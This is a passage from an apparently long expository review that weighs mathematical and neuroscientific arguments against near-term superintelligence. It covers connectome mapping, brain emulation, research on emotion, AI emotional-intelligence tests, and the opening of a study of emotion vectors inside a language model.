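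A small example shows how much the source of the data matters. Take a function that gives a yes or no for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. If the function is arbitrary, an engineer who has seen every answer but one still has to guess the last. Now suppose she knows that the function is linear, meaning that the answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of 1s fall in certain positions. She doesn't know which positions, but she can test the first by trying a string whose only 1 is there, and a "yes" means that the position counts. Twenty such examples, one for each position, give her all 1,048,576 answers. Any 20 examples will do if she couldn't have worked out the answer to any of them from the others.

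This comparison is a little unfair to van Rooij and colleagues, because they don't assume that the data are arbitrary, and they grant that a short program fits them. Their hard cases are more like breaking a cipher. A few messages and their encrypted versions may be enough to determine the key, but finding it may mean trying every key. That is easy for a 20-bit key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Structure in human behaviour therefore helps only if a learning method can find it.

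Guerzhoy argues that human data are far from arbitrary. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images contain parts within parts. A learning method can also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. No method is best for every possible problem, but the right bias can make a particular problem easy. Convolutional networks suit photographs because they look for the same features across the whole picture. The clock-arithmetic network needed only 30% of the sums because its training favoured a general rule, whereas no training could have filled in the rest of an arbitrary table. Children learn to talk largely from the speech around them, so human language can't be as hard as a cipher for every learner. None of this shows that engineers will find the right biases for everything people do, and Guerzhoy accepts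 that they may never do so.

Van Rooij and colleagues also never define "human-like" behaviour mathematically. They describe it as whatever people might do, and Guerzhoy argues that without a precise description, nobody can prove a theorem about how hard it is to learn. He compares their reasoning to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to an NP-hard family. The puzzle might be one of the easy ones, like the seating plan with two tables.

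Guerzhoy answers one possible repair to the proof, which is to find a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can follow algorithms, so the records of their behaviour might include the inputs and outputs of programs that no learner could work out. He replies that people can't hold much in their heads and often need pen and paper. If the data include their written steps, learning may become easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, neither a machine nor a human observer could learn to predict the output.

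The rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, according to the references in Guerzhoy (2026), *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Guerzhoy discusses one possible defence, which he finds in their paper and in a post by van Rooij on X. The defence is that the proof covers only data a computer can sample quickly, so the data aren't completely arbitrary. He replies that this still allows data that people would never produce, such as ungrammatical strings.

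In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from our own existence. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the second much harder to believe. The argument works better against a general claim that human-level language is out of reach than against the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution didn't produce people by studying records of human behaviour.

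### The argument from Gödel

A different mathematical argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Roughly, the theorem is that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* (2026) uses incompleteness to argue that people can do things computers can't. Its example is Kruskal's tree theorem, which mathematicians can prove by moving to a stronger system of logic. According to the paper, computers can't construct the proof and so arguably can't understand it.

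The paper also grants that a computer can check a proof in set theory. This undermines most of its argument, because a program that can check proofs can, in principle, find them by generating every possible string of symbols and checking each one. The search would be extremely slow, but Gödel's theorem isn't about speed. AI systems have also found new proofs without searching this way.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

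Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because of what the brain is like. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument from four premises:

1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
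4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.

Therefore nobody can engineer AGI, let alone anything more intelligent than a human.

In complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, averaging behaviour over time and space loses information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. In a marriage, for example, a remark about the dishes may go back to a quarrel ten years ago, and averaging many remarks about dishes won't explain it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

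William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, points out that the first premise mentions only the functions of the brain, which something other than a brain might perform. He also rejects the standard that Landgrebe and Smith set. They want self-driving cars, for instance, to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers lack. Rapaport thinks what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a new kind.

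Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but he suspects that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is circular. If complex systems are by definition ones that nobody can predictively model, then calling the brain complex assumes what Landgrebe and Smith need to prove. Experts they cite even write that "complex systems are algorithmic". He adds that the real question for AI is whether cognition has to be a complex system, which doesn't follow from the brain being one.

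The premise about emulation seems the weakest. Rapaport's distinction between simulation and emulation is much like the one between replicating a function and replicating its mechanism, and he thinks simulation is a more reasonable goal. An AGI only has to fall within the range of human intelligence. There is also no generic human brain, so an engineer would have to choose a particular person's brain to emulate.

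Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model complex systems because such systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport replies that they would have to rule out unknown types as well. He finds a telling omission in their list of the logics that a computer can handle. They give three, and he names three more. His reply is a good answer to a claim of impossibility, but it gives little support to anyone who expects AGI soon, since new mathematics could take a long time to arrive.

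Rapaport has a better reply when he asks why an AGI would need to predict a complex system at all. Weather is a complex system, and a simulator can't predict whether it will rain in Paris a month from today, but it can produce a month of realistic Parisian weather. Similarly, a machine can converse without predicting what the other person will say, as people do. Language models trained largely on human-written text already converse, and a long context window lets them draw on far more than the last step or two. The claim that no adequate training material exists therefore now looks wrong, at least for written conversation.

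### If either argument were right

If the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, nobody could build a human-like machine in a reasonable time by learning from records of what people do. But a superintelligence would not have to resemble people to outperform them. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked also lets a system learn from something other than human behaviour.

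The theorem would matter more for work that a superintelligence couldn't do well without understanding people, such as negotiation. But the machine would be competing with human negotiators, who also learned about people partly from examples and often misjudge them.

Much the same applies to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. If they are right about complex systems, a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict an economy or a war. But people can't either, and to outperform people the machine would only have to be wrong less often. Their argument, like Olkowski's, implies that superintelligence will never arrive, so it doesn't support an estimate that it is decades away.

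Their argument, like Horgan's against uploading minds, would count most against whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to behave as the brain does. Even then, the copy would only have to respond as that person plausibly might. It wouldn't have to predict what the person will actually say, any more than one identical twin has to predict the other. Whether anyone can build such a copy depends largely on how much of a brain scientists can measure.

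## How much of the brain has been mapped

Neuroscientists have a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, but they have imaged less than a millionth of a human brain in the same detail. This seems to support the second premise of the mapping argument, that nobody will know the mechanisms of human thought for decades. But "mapped" can mean three things, and some may take much longer than others.

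Mapping a brain can mean recording which neurons connect to which, in a map called a connectome. It can also mean being able to predict activity, such as which neurons will fire when a mouse watches a new film. Or it can mean being able to explain how the brain works, as Nanda and colleagues did for an artificial neural network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock.

Scientists have mapped the wiring of a ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass, and they can explain how it works. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how the connections track the fly's rotation by shifting activity around the ring as it turns. Scientists understand few other circuits this well.

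### The wiring maps

To make a connectome, researchers stain a dead animal's brain with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The first connectome, in 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers' computer, which had 64 KB of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. The project took 15 years.

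*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's whole brain. Software did the first tracing. Correcting it took laboratories and volunteers 33 person-years, by Mineault's account.

The MICrONS project covered only a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, but it recorded activity as well as wiring. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that the team recorded around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched natural and artificial scenes, then imaged the same piece of brain with an electron microscope.

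The newest map, from September 2026, is of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles. The neuron count in the table below comes from WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and the number of connections comes from Darth Sahara's Russian news report *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026).

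| What the map covers | Year | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 300 | about 5,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, about half the central brain | 2020 | about 20,000 | 14 million |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million |
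| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million |

The largest human sample mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as the female fly's, or a little over 19 doublings. Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete map grew from 300 neurons to 139,255, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, a complete map of a human brain would arrive around 2107.

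But the answer depends almost entirely on where the trend starts, since all three calculations use the same formula and end point. Starting from the half-brain map of 2020 gives a date of about 2052, while starting from the larva map of 2023 gives 2028, which is absurd. The trend rests on very few maps, and the record jumps whenever somebody finishes mapping a bigger animal's brain. Between 2024 and 2026, the record rose by only a fifth.

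Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost fell by the same proportion again, the total would be about $52 billion, which a large government could afford. Both totals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricately branched than those of a fish larva. The images alone would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

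On the other hand, past progress came from a tiny field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation. The pace so far therefore reflects how little effort has gone into the problem as well as how hard it is, and a government that wanted a human connectome badly enough could probably make faster progress.

### Why the roundworm's wiring was not enough

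Scientists have had the roundworm's connectome for 40 years, but this wiring map has not been enough for them to understand its nervous system, which has only 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, can demonstrate basic crawling but not the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes following smells, seeking out a preferred temperature and learning to avoid things that have harmed it. According to the website State of Brain Emulation 2025, sceptics cite the lack of a convincing digital worm as a reason to doubt that anything bigger can be simulated.

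One reason is that a connectome leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It may show that neuron A makes ten connections to neuron B, but not how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross. It may not show whether A makes B more or less likely to fire. Researchers can infer some of this from the chemicals a neuron releases. For the worm, they have direct electrical measurements of only a few of the relevant components, so OpenWorm had to fill in the rest from other species.

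The worm's neurons also communicate through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can affect cells with no direct connection to the one that released them. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often took different routes from those expected from the anatomy.

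The 1986 map was also flawed because it combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male, but more recent maps have largely fixed that. The missing measurements of activity are harder to get because a worm bends constantly as it crawls, which makes its neurons difficult to track under a microscope. For one of the better data sets, researchers recorded each of about 60 moving worms for 16 minutes, capturing about 150 head neurons per worm at fewer than two images a second.

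So the worm's history only partly supports the mapping argument. It shows that scientists can map a nervous system's wiring decades before they can explain how it works. But for most of those 40 years, nobody had the tools to watch or control large numbers of the worm's neurons, so the delay doesn't show that 300 neurons are too complex to understand. A newer simulation, BAAIWorm, reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl and some of its basic sensing in 2024.

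### How much detail one neuron needs

Even with a perfect wiring diagram, a researcher has to decide how to model each cell. Most simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Inputs raise its voltage, some of the voltage leaks away, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a tenth of the voltage leaks away every millisecond:

new voltage = 0.9 × old voltage + input

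With a steady input of 0.09, the voltage climbs towards 0.9 and the neuron never fires, but with an input of 0.11, the voltage passes the firing threshold of 1 after 23 milliseconds and the neuron fires repeatedly. A small error in the strength of a connection can therefore determine whether a neuron fires, and the connectome does not give that strength.

A simulation that guesses the strengths of connections can still work to some extent. Mineault describes work from 2024 in which Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly connectome, giving every neuron identical settings. They estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and tuned a single overall multiplier by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, the model produced simple behaviour. The wiring of a fly's brain evidently carries a lot of information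 about what the brain does.

Real neurons are much more complicated than this formula. They have long branches, and signals can interact on a branch before they reach the cell body, so more detailed models divide each neuron into several compartments. Each compartment can have its own mixture of the dozens of kinds of ion channel, the tiny gates that let electric charge in and out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, depending on the level of detail. They leave open whether a faithful copy needs only neurons and synapses, or also hormones, supporting cells and perhaps single molecules.

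The units in a language model are even simpler than the leaky neuron, because they have no voltage that builds up over time. Neuron counts are therefore a poor way to compare a brain with an AI system. Reproducing what a brain does may not require all the complications of a real neuron, some of which may exist because cells are made of fat and salt water.

### Predicting activity without explaining it

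Scientists can now predict the activity of some neurons fairly well, at least for short periods or in a small region. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, which forecast activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes an AI model trained on the responses of more than 70,000 mouse neurons to natural videos. The model can also predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data.

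Such a model can predict without explaining, as a tide table does. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on these models in the hope that they will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the models will help anyone understand the brain. Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, debated the question in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026.

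These models can be useful in practice even if they explain nothing by themselves. A researcher can run a million experiments on a model of a mouse's cortex and then check only the most interesting ones in a mouse. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), from the MICrONS project, took a similar approach. It trained a network to predict the responses of about 76,000 neurons, used the network to work out what each neuron responds to, and compared the results with the wiring. The comparison produced a general rule for how neurons in the mouse visual cortex connect. Prediction helped with explanation here, though a rule about wiring is still far from an account of how a mouse sees.

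### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation has to work for the same reasons as the original brain, even if nobody can explain them. Making one takes four steps:

1. **Scan.** Record as many neurons as possible in the living animal, then preserve its brain, slice it and image it.
2. **Reconstruct.** Trace the neurons and their connections through the images, and identify the types of cells and synapses.
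3. **Fit.** Choose a mathematical model of the neuron and adjust its unknown numbers until the simulated activity matches the recordings.
4. **Run.** Connect the model to a real or simulated body, and check its activity and behaviour against the animal's.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how an emulation differs from a simulation using the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style perfectly, but if it were asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

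Nobody has yet emulated any animal by this standard. Fitting is the hardest step. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The best attempts reached about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in roundworms. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Activity in a living brain must be recorded as it happens, whereas dead tissue can be imaged slowly, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain extremely difficult. They propose to learn from small animals how structure determines activity and then apply what they learn to larger brains. This may not work well because, as Mineault notes, wiring drives function in flies, while function in the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning.

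Work on the fly is the furthest along. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself under the control of a model of the FlyWire connectome. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulation's behavioural accuracy is 91%, but that it cannot form memories because its connections never change. After the male fly's connectome came out in September, people on social media connected it to video games such as Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of those whose code he could find, the connectome alone did not turn sensory input into movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

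Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked like a real fly. Since a worm has no legs and its nervous system has no instructions for using them, the skill must have come from the training. A figure like Eon's 91% therefore can't show by itself that the fly's brain is controlling its movement.

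Comparing a simulated fly's neural activity with a living fly's is a much better test than checking whether it walks realistically. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus presented a model that links the fly's connectome to its 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), cues to walk left or right produced patterns in the model's neurons running from brain to nerve cord that resembled those in living flies. Activating the same neurons in the model made the simulated fly turn as it walked. This evidence covers only one group of neurons and one kind of movement.

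According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is increasingly plausible that researchers will faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades" away. The mapping argument's timescale would therefore be about right if superintelligence required human brain emulation.

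### What neuroscientists forecast in 2014

Estimates like these deserve some suspicion, and past predictions are a useful check on them. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) revisits a book of essays from November 2014 in which leading neuroscientists described where their field was heading.

The plans to collect data did well. Scientists at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Paul Allen had founded, proposed to catalogue the mouse brain's cell types, their connections and their responses to images. They did, and the data are free to download. Allen paid for some of the most successful brain mapping of the period, while arguing that a complexity brake would slow scientists' efforts to understand the results.

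The plan to simulate a brain did badly. The Human Brain Project had about a billion euros and ten years, and its most prominent aim was to build large simulations of rodent and human brains. Its founder, Henry Markram, had told a TED audience in 2009 that if his earlier project succeeded, he would send a hologram of an emulated brain to speak to them in ten years. He lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building software and databases for other researchers. Mineault blames poor management and the decision to simulate details that nobody had measured. In the 2014 book, the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had warned that such simulations were unlikely to reveal what a circuit computes.

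The book's sceptical afterword, written as a message from 2064, predicted that the public would turn against the Human Brain Project in the 2020s, but the backlash came years earlier. Mineault concludes more broadly that projects with a detailed plan, a budget and an organisation behind them can generally meet their goals, but that people are "very bad at predicting exponential technology".

A few projects in one book are a small sample, and some contributors were forecasting their own work. Still, the pattern fits the roundworm's history. A forecast of when somebody will image a mouse brain deserves some trust because it depends on funding and microscopes. The second premise of the mapping argument is a forecast of when somebody will explain thought, which deserves much less trust, whether the predicted wait is ten years or fifty.

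### Is AI speeding up the mapping?

AI has already made tracing much cheaper. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for a connectome of a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the latest AI methods had cut key tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. They judged that this reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for pieces of a few cubic millimetres. If that held for the whole brain, the mouse connectome would cost around half a billion dollars. AI-based compression can also shrink the images by a factor of up to 128.

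The finished maps do not yet show this gain. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that proofreading the male fly map took 44 person-years. That is about half an hour of work per neuron, much the same as for FlyWire. The male fly map took ten years to make, so much of the checking probably relied on older software. But at the same rate, 86 billion neurons would take more than 20 million person-years, so a human connectome is not feasible unless software does nearly all the checking.

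AI also helps with modelling. The same article describes how Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the male fly's connectome into Minecraft two days after its publication. We learn little about flies from his project, but a few years ago it would have taken a student much longer. Researchers can now try many more models of a circuit, and AI may help them find one that explains it.

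AI helps much less with recording activity in living brains. Better software can't make a mouse's skull transparent or a fluorescent dye respond faster, though it can help researchers choose which neurons to record and infer some of the activity they miss. If superintelligence did have to wait for brain science, AI would probably shorten the wait, but by less than the falling cost of tracing suggests, because recording would still delay the work.

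## What emotion does in humans and what AI has of it

Steve Wozniak doubted that AI could replace a human being who has emotions and cares about things. Whether a lack of emotion would delay superintelligence depends on what emotions do for people besides feeling good or bad.

Suppose a woman is finishing a report at work when she sees six missed calls from her son's school. Fear changes her priorities, and the report stops mattering. It also makes leaving now feel better than staying another ten minutes, before she has listed the reasons for either. If she missed the calls because she had silenced her phone, guilt will probably make her leave the sound on in future. A colleague sees the fear on her face and offers to take over her next meeting.

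A machine that did everything people do would need some way to do all four jobs. Most research on whether people could manage without emotion concerns the job of marking options as good or bad.

### Damasio and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. They scored normally on intelligence tests and could solve problems in a laboratory, but in daily life they kept making decisions that lost them money and friends, and they didn't learn from the results.

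Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for instance with a racing heart or sweating palms, and the brain stores the reaction with the kind of situation that caused it. When a similar choice comes up, the brain revives the reaction, which puts the person off the bad option before she has worked out why it is bad. Damasio thought his patients' injuries had broken this link, so they could know an option was bad and still feel no reluctance to choose it.

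His colleague Antoine Bechara designed the Iowa gambling task to test this. A player draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins some play money, but some cards also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payoffs, which repeat roughly every ten cards:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
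|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much, but anyone who keeps choosing them loses money overall. Healthy players gradually move to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage continue to pick A and B.

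*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) measured how much the players sweated and asked them what they knew about the game. Before healthy players could say which decks were risky, they had started to sweat when about to draw from those decks and had started to choose well. The patients never developed this warning response. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly. The researchers concluded that without this response, "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

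Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains, they thought Bechara's open-ended questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked players to rate each deck, give reasons and estimate its average wins and losses. The answers showed that players knew the good strategy more reliably than they followed it. So the healthy players' early good choices may have come from ordinary knowledge, without a hunch from the body.

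In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the challenge had tested no patients and taken no skin measurements. They also argued that a gap between knowing and doing is what their hypothesis is about. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the most striking claim of the 1997 experiment, that the body reacts to the bad decks before the player knows they are bad. Other researchers later combined skin measurements with better questions about what players knew. Most of their players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and the researchers found no earlier warning response that differed between good and bad decks.

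Decks A and B are better for the first few cards, so a simpler explanation of the patients' behaviour may be that they are bad at unlearning a preference. The body's role is also doubtful. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions "rather overwhelming". Damasio's theory itself allows for an "as-if body loop", in which the brain skips the bodily reaction and uses a stored version of it. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, he and his colleagues think that this happens more often than not.

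The patients still show that someone can reason well and yet manage their life badly, which is a reason not to judge an AI system only by its test scores. But if the brain can usually mark options as good or bad without involving the body, a machine might not need a body to do it either.

### Experts disagree about what emotion is

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine* that emotions are different ways of thinking, each suited to a different kind of problem. He proposed that the brain has mechanisms that recognise the kind of problem and switch on a suitable way of thinking. For example, an angry man stops weighing the other side's interests and acts faster, which can be useful if someone is robbing him. The neurologist Richard Restak complained in a review that Minsky was less effective at relating these functions to what goes on in the brain.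 That is a weakness in a theory of the brain, but an engineer could build a system that switches between ways of thinking without knowing how the brain does it.

One of the deepest disagreements among brain scientists is whether people inherit their emotions or learn them. Jaak Panksepp thought that mammals inherit a small set of emotional systems, which Olkowski lists as seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. In Panksepp's view, a frightened rat and a frightened person use much the same ancient systems deep in the brain, and the person's thoughts about the fear come later, from newer parts.

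In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and tries to interpret the sensations that come back, using concepts learned from other people. She thinks the brain has no fear circuit. A pounding heart can be fear before an exam and excitement before a date, partly because the brain applies a different concept. People who grow up with different emotion concepts may therefore have different emotions.

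This disagreement arguably supports the mapping argument's second premise. If experts can't agree on whether fear has its own circuit, they are unlikely to publish a full account of how fear works soon.

But the disagreement is a problem for the claim that someone must map emotion before anyone can build it, because an engineer would need to know different things under each theory. If Panksepp was right, she would need to know what the old circuits do. If Barrett is right, a perfect map of one person's brain would leave out much of what matters, because the concepts come from a culture. Cultures write many of their concepts down, and language models learn from text. Models could therefore pick up much of what Barrett calls emotion without anyone settling the argument, though they would still lack the body whose sensations the concepts are meant to explain.

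### What the tests of emotional understanding measure

Functional replication, which means doing what a capacity does by any method, is the easiest of the three senses to test. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five tests designed for people to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students.

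| Test | What the test-taker has to do | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone in a short story most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Pick the two emotions that best fit a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in distress | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts for handling one's own emotion at work | 86% | 56% |
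| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose among joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In a harder one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts to cry ten minutes before your meeting.

The models may have seen the questions during training, since some of the tests are available online, but Schlegel and colleagues' second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave both old and new versions to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult overall. Most of the new scenarios were not paraphrases of the old ones. A system that had only memorised the answers could hardly have written them.

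A more serious objection is that the tests measure knowledge about emotion, and a person can know how to respond to a crying colleague without doing it. Most of the tests take their right answers from a psychological theory, so a model trained on the theory has an advantage over a student who hasn't read it. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out that the STEU measures whether someone can name an emotion, not whether any resulting action would help. The test also relies on Western ideas about how people show feelings.

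Newer tests come closer to measuring behaviour, and AI does less well on them. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 questions and dialogue scenarios. In English, no model answered more than about 38% of the questions on hidden emotions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotions but came eighth out of nine in English conversations and last in Chinese ones. In one Chinese scenario, a wife described making a candlelit anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of solutions, as some people would.

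The hidden-emotion scores may partly reflect debatable official answers. In one scenario, a junior employee responds to vague criticism from a senior colleague by asking whether the colleague has any specific suggestions. Most models labeled the employee's emotion as grievance, while the official answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Many people might agree with the models' answer.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking the people who had the emotions. Eleven participants had 200 conversations with AI models and recorded how they felt and which replies they preferred. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had to predict which of two replies a participant had preferred. The best, Opus 4.7, was right 64.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet it came last at predicting participants' yes-or-no answers about how they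 wanted the AI to behave. Skill at one part of emotional understanding is evidently a poor guide to skill at the others. A close friend would probably do better than 65%, but a stranger reading the conversation might not.

The gap seems to be bigger for tone of voice. In *EmoS* (2026), a test of spoken emotion, people scored 84.8 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio scored 54.1, while guessing would give about 26. Text-only tests could not have detected this gap. It may have narrowed since, because GPT-4o-Audio is an old model.

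Psychologists also distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, responding to it emotionally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, tentatively concludes that models are stronger at the cognitive kind. But "affective empathy" is ambiguous, like "memory" in the mapping argument. The survey takes it to imply something close to real feeling, while *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as producing a response that fits the other person's state. AI replies that readers rated as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders already count as a success by that definition. A questionnaire can't establish whether a model has the kind of feeling the survey means, because the model may say it shares someone's sadness only because people write such things.

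### Emotion concepts inside the models

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. As a model reads, each layer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers wanted to know whether particular patterns in these numbers stood for particular emotions, and what would happen if they changed those patterns.

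1. They chose 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "vengeful", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each, in which a character feels the emotion but the story never names it.
2. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded the activations.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is that emotion's vector: vector for "desperate" = average for desperate stories − average for all stories.
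4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, since those probably had nothing to do with emotion.

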